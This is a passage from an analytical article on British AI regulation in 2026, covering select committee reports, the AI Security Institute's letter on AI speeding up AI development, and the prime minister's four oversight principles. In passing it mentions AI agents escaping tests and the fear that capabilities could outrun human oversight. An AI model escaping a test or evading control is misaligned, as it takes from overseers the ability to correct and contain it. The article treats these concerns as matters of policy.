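| Main instrument | A dedicated AI law and a regulator for the whole supply chain | Powers over access, testing, reporting and release, with a duty to prevent harm |
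| Typical case | Software that wrongly flags a worker | An agent that escapes a test |
| International part | Uses the Council of Europe's AI convention as a framework | Wants a new convention on AI safety in 2027 |

The reports overlap more than their headlines suggest. The business committee included liability and redress among the gaps it identified, and proposed a framework of digital rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined how developers design and test AI systems, as well as how employers and police use them.

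Still, one organisation would struggle to do both jobs. Checking whether a new model can hack a bank requires a few highly paid specialists with privileged access to a handful of companies, while handling complaints about recruitment software requires lawyers and investigators who can deal with thousands of employers. If ministers created a single regulator, it would probably give most of its attention to the latest crisis, and in autumn 2026 the crises were about escaping agents.

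The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate for the first job. One argument against giving it enforcement powers is that companies share models and speak candidly because the Institute can't punish them. The business committee praised that voluntary cooperation and wanted to protect it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the Institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. But companies were reportedly withholding models in September even though the Institute had no enforcement powers. As a compromise, the Institute could keep testing and advising while another body demanded the models and issued the orders.

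### The prime minister reads a letter

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees. Byrne asked him about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

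De Zoete, who had testified in October, and his fellow director Nate Burnikell signed the letter, which the Institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages Burnham read, they wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

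The Institute was more cautious than Byrne, who spoke as if companies were already removing people from the process. It treated that as an open possibility. Burnham then went a little further than the letter, saying that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The passages he read give no size or date for the acceleration.

US senators had already heard this claim. Altman had told a US senator in 2025 about AI that helps create its successors, and Kokotajlo had warned the Senate about automated research in September. In Britain the claim now came from the government's own testers, who had seen unreleased models and had no product to sell. The Institute has an interest in its own budget and importance, but officials who sign a letter to the prime minister risk their reputations if they exaggerate. Their repeated admissions of uncertainty make the letter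 more credible.

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, or more than six times the average for those months. He gave no totals, so the rise could be from 2 reports a month to 13, or from 200 to 1,300. Reports may also have increased because victims had become quicker to suspect AI. The figure supports his statement that "something is changing", but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from more attacks.

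He then set out four principles:

- People must control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", must be able to check how developers manage risks.
- AI should be a force for good, which includes keeping powerful models in the hands of good actors.

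Byrne said these principles echoed his committee's report, and the first three correspond to gaps in its list. The last may touch on the gap about irreversible release, since nobody can keep a freely downloadable model from bad actors. But Burnham credited the Institute, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told the government that intervention was needed. The proposal for embedded experts also resembles what Marius Hobbhahn had asked of US senators two months earlier. The committee may have influenced Burnham, but the similarity is weak evidence of that because so many people were proposing similar principles.

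The principles don't cover liability, redress, whistleblowers or discrimination, so someone wrongly flagged by software would gain little from them. The companies Burnham had consulted would have had less reason to raise these subjects than to raise the dangers of a rival's model.

Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried. His answer did not address who decides what an independent expert may publish. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had faced the same problem. Independent verification means little if the company under examination controls what the experts publish.

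### What the government has promised

Ministers' commitments were firmer at the start of 2025. In its January reply to the earlier Commons inquiry, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to define the Institute's role in an Act of Parliament, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That July, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether tests before release would become compulsory, and replied in writing that the government "will bring forward AI legislation".

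By January 2026 Narayan was defending regulation at the point of use, and by September every option was under consideration. In November the business committee wrote that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he called his principles the start of a conversation. The principles include no bill or deadline, and no power for the Institute to demand a model or stop its release. International work could help with American and Chinese developers, whom British law reaches poorly. It could also give ministers a reason to postpone a national law in the hope of a global agreement.

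The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already considering, is the closest thing to legislation on the subject. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to compare the bill's protections with the evidence on safety testing and incident reporting. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and its reply to the ten gaps is due in January 2027.
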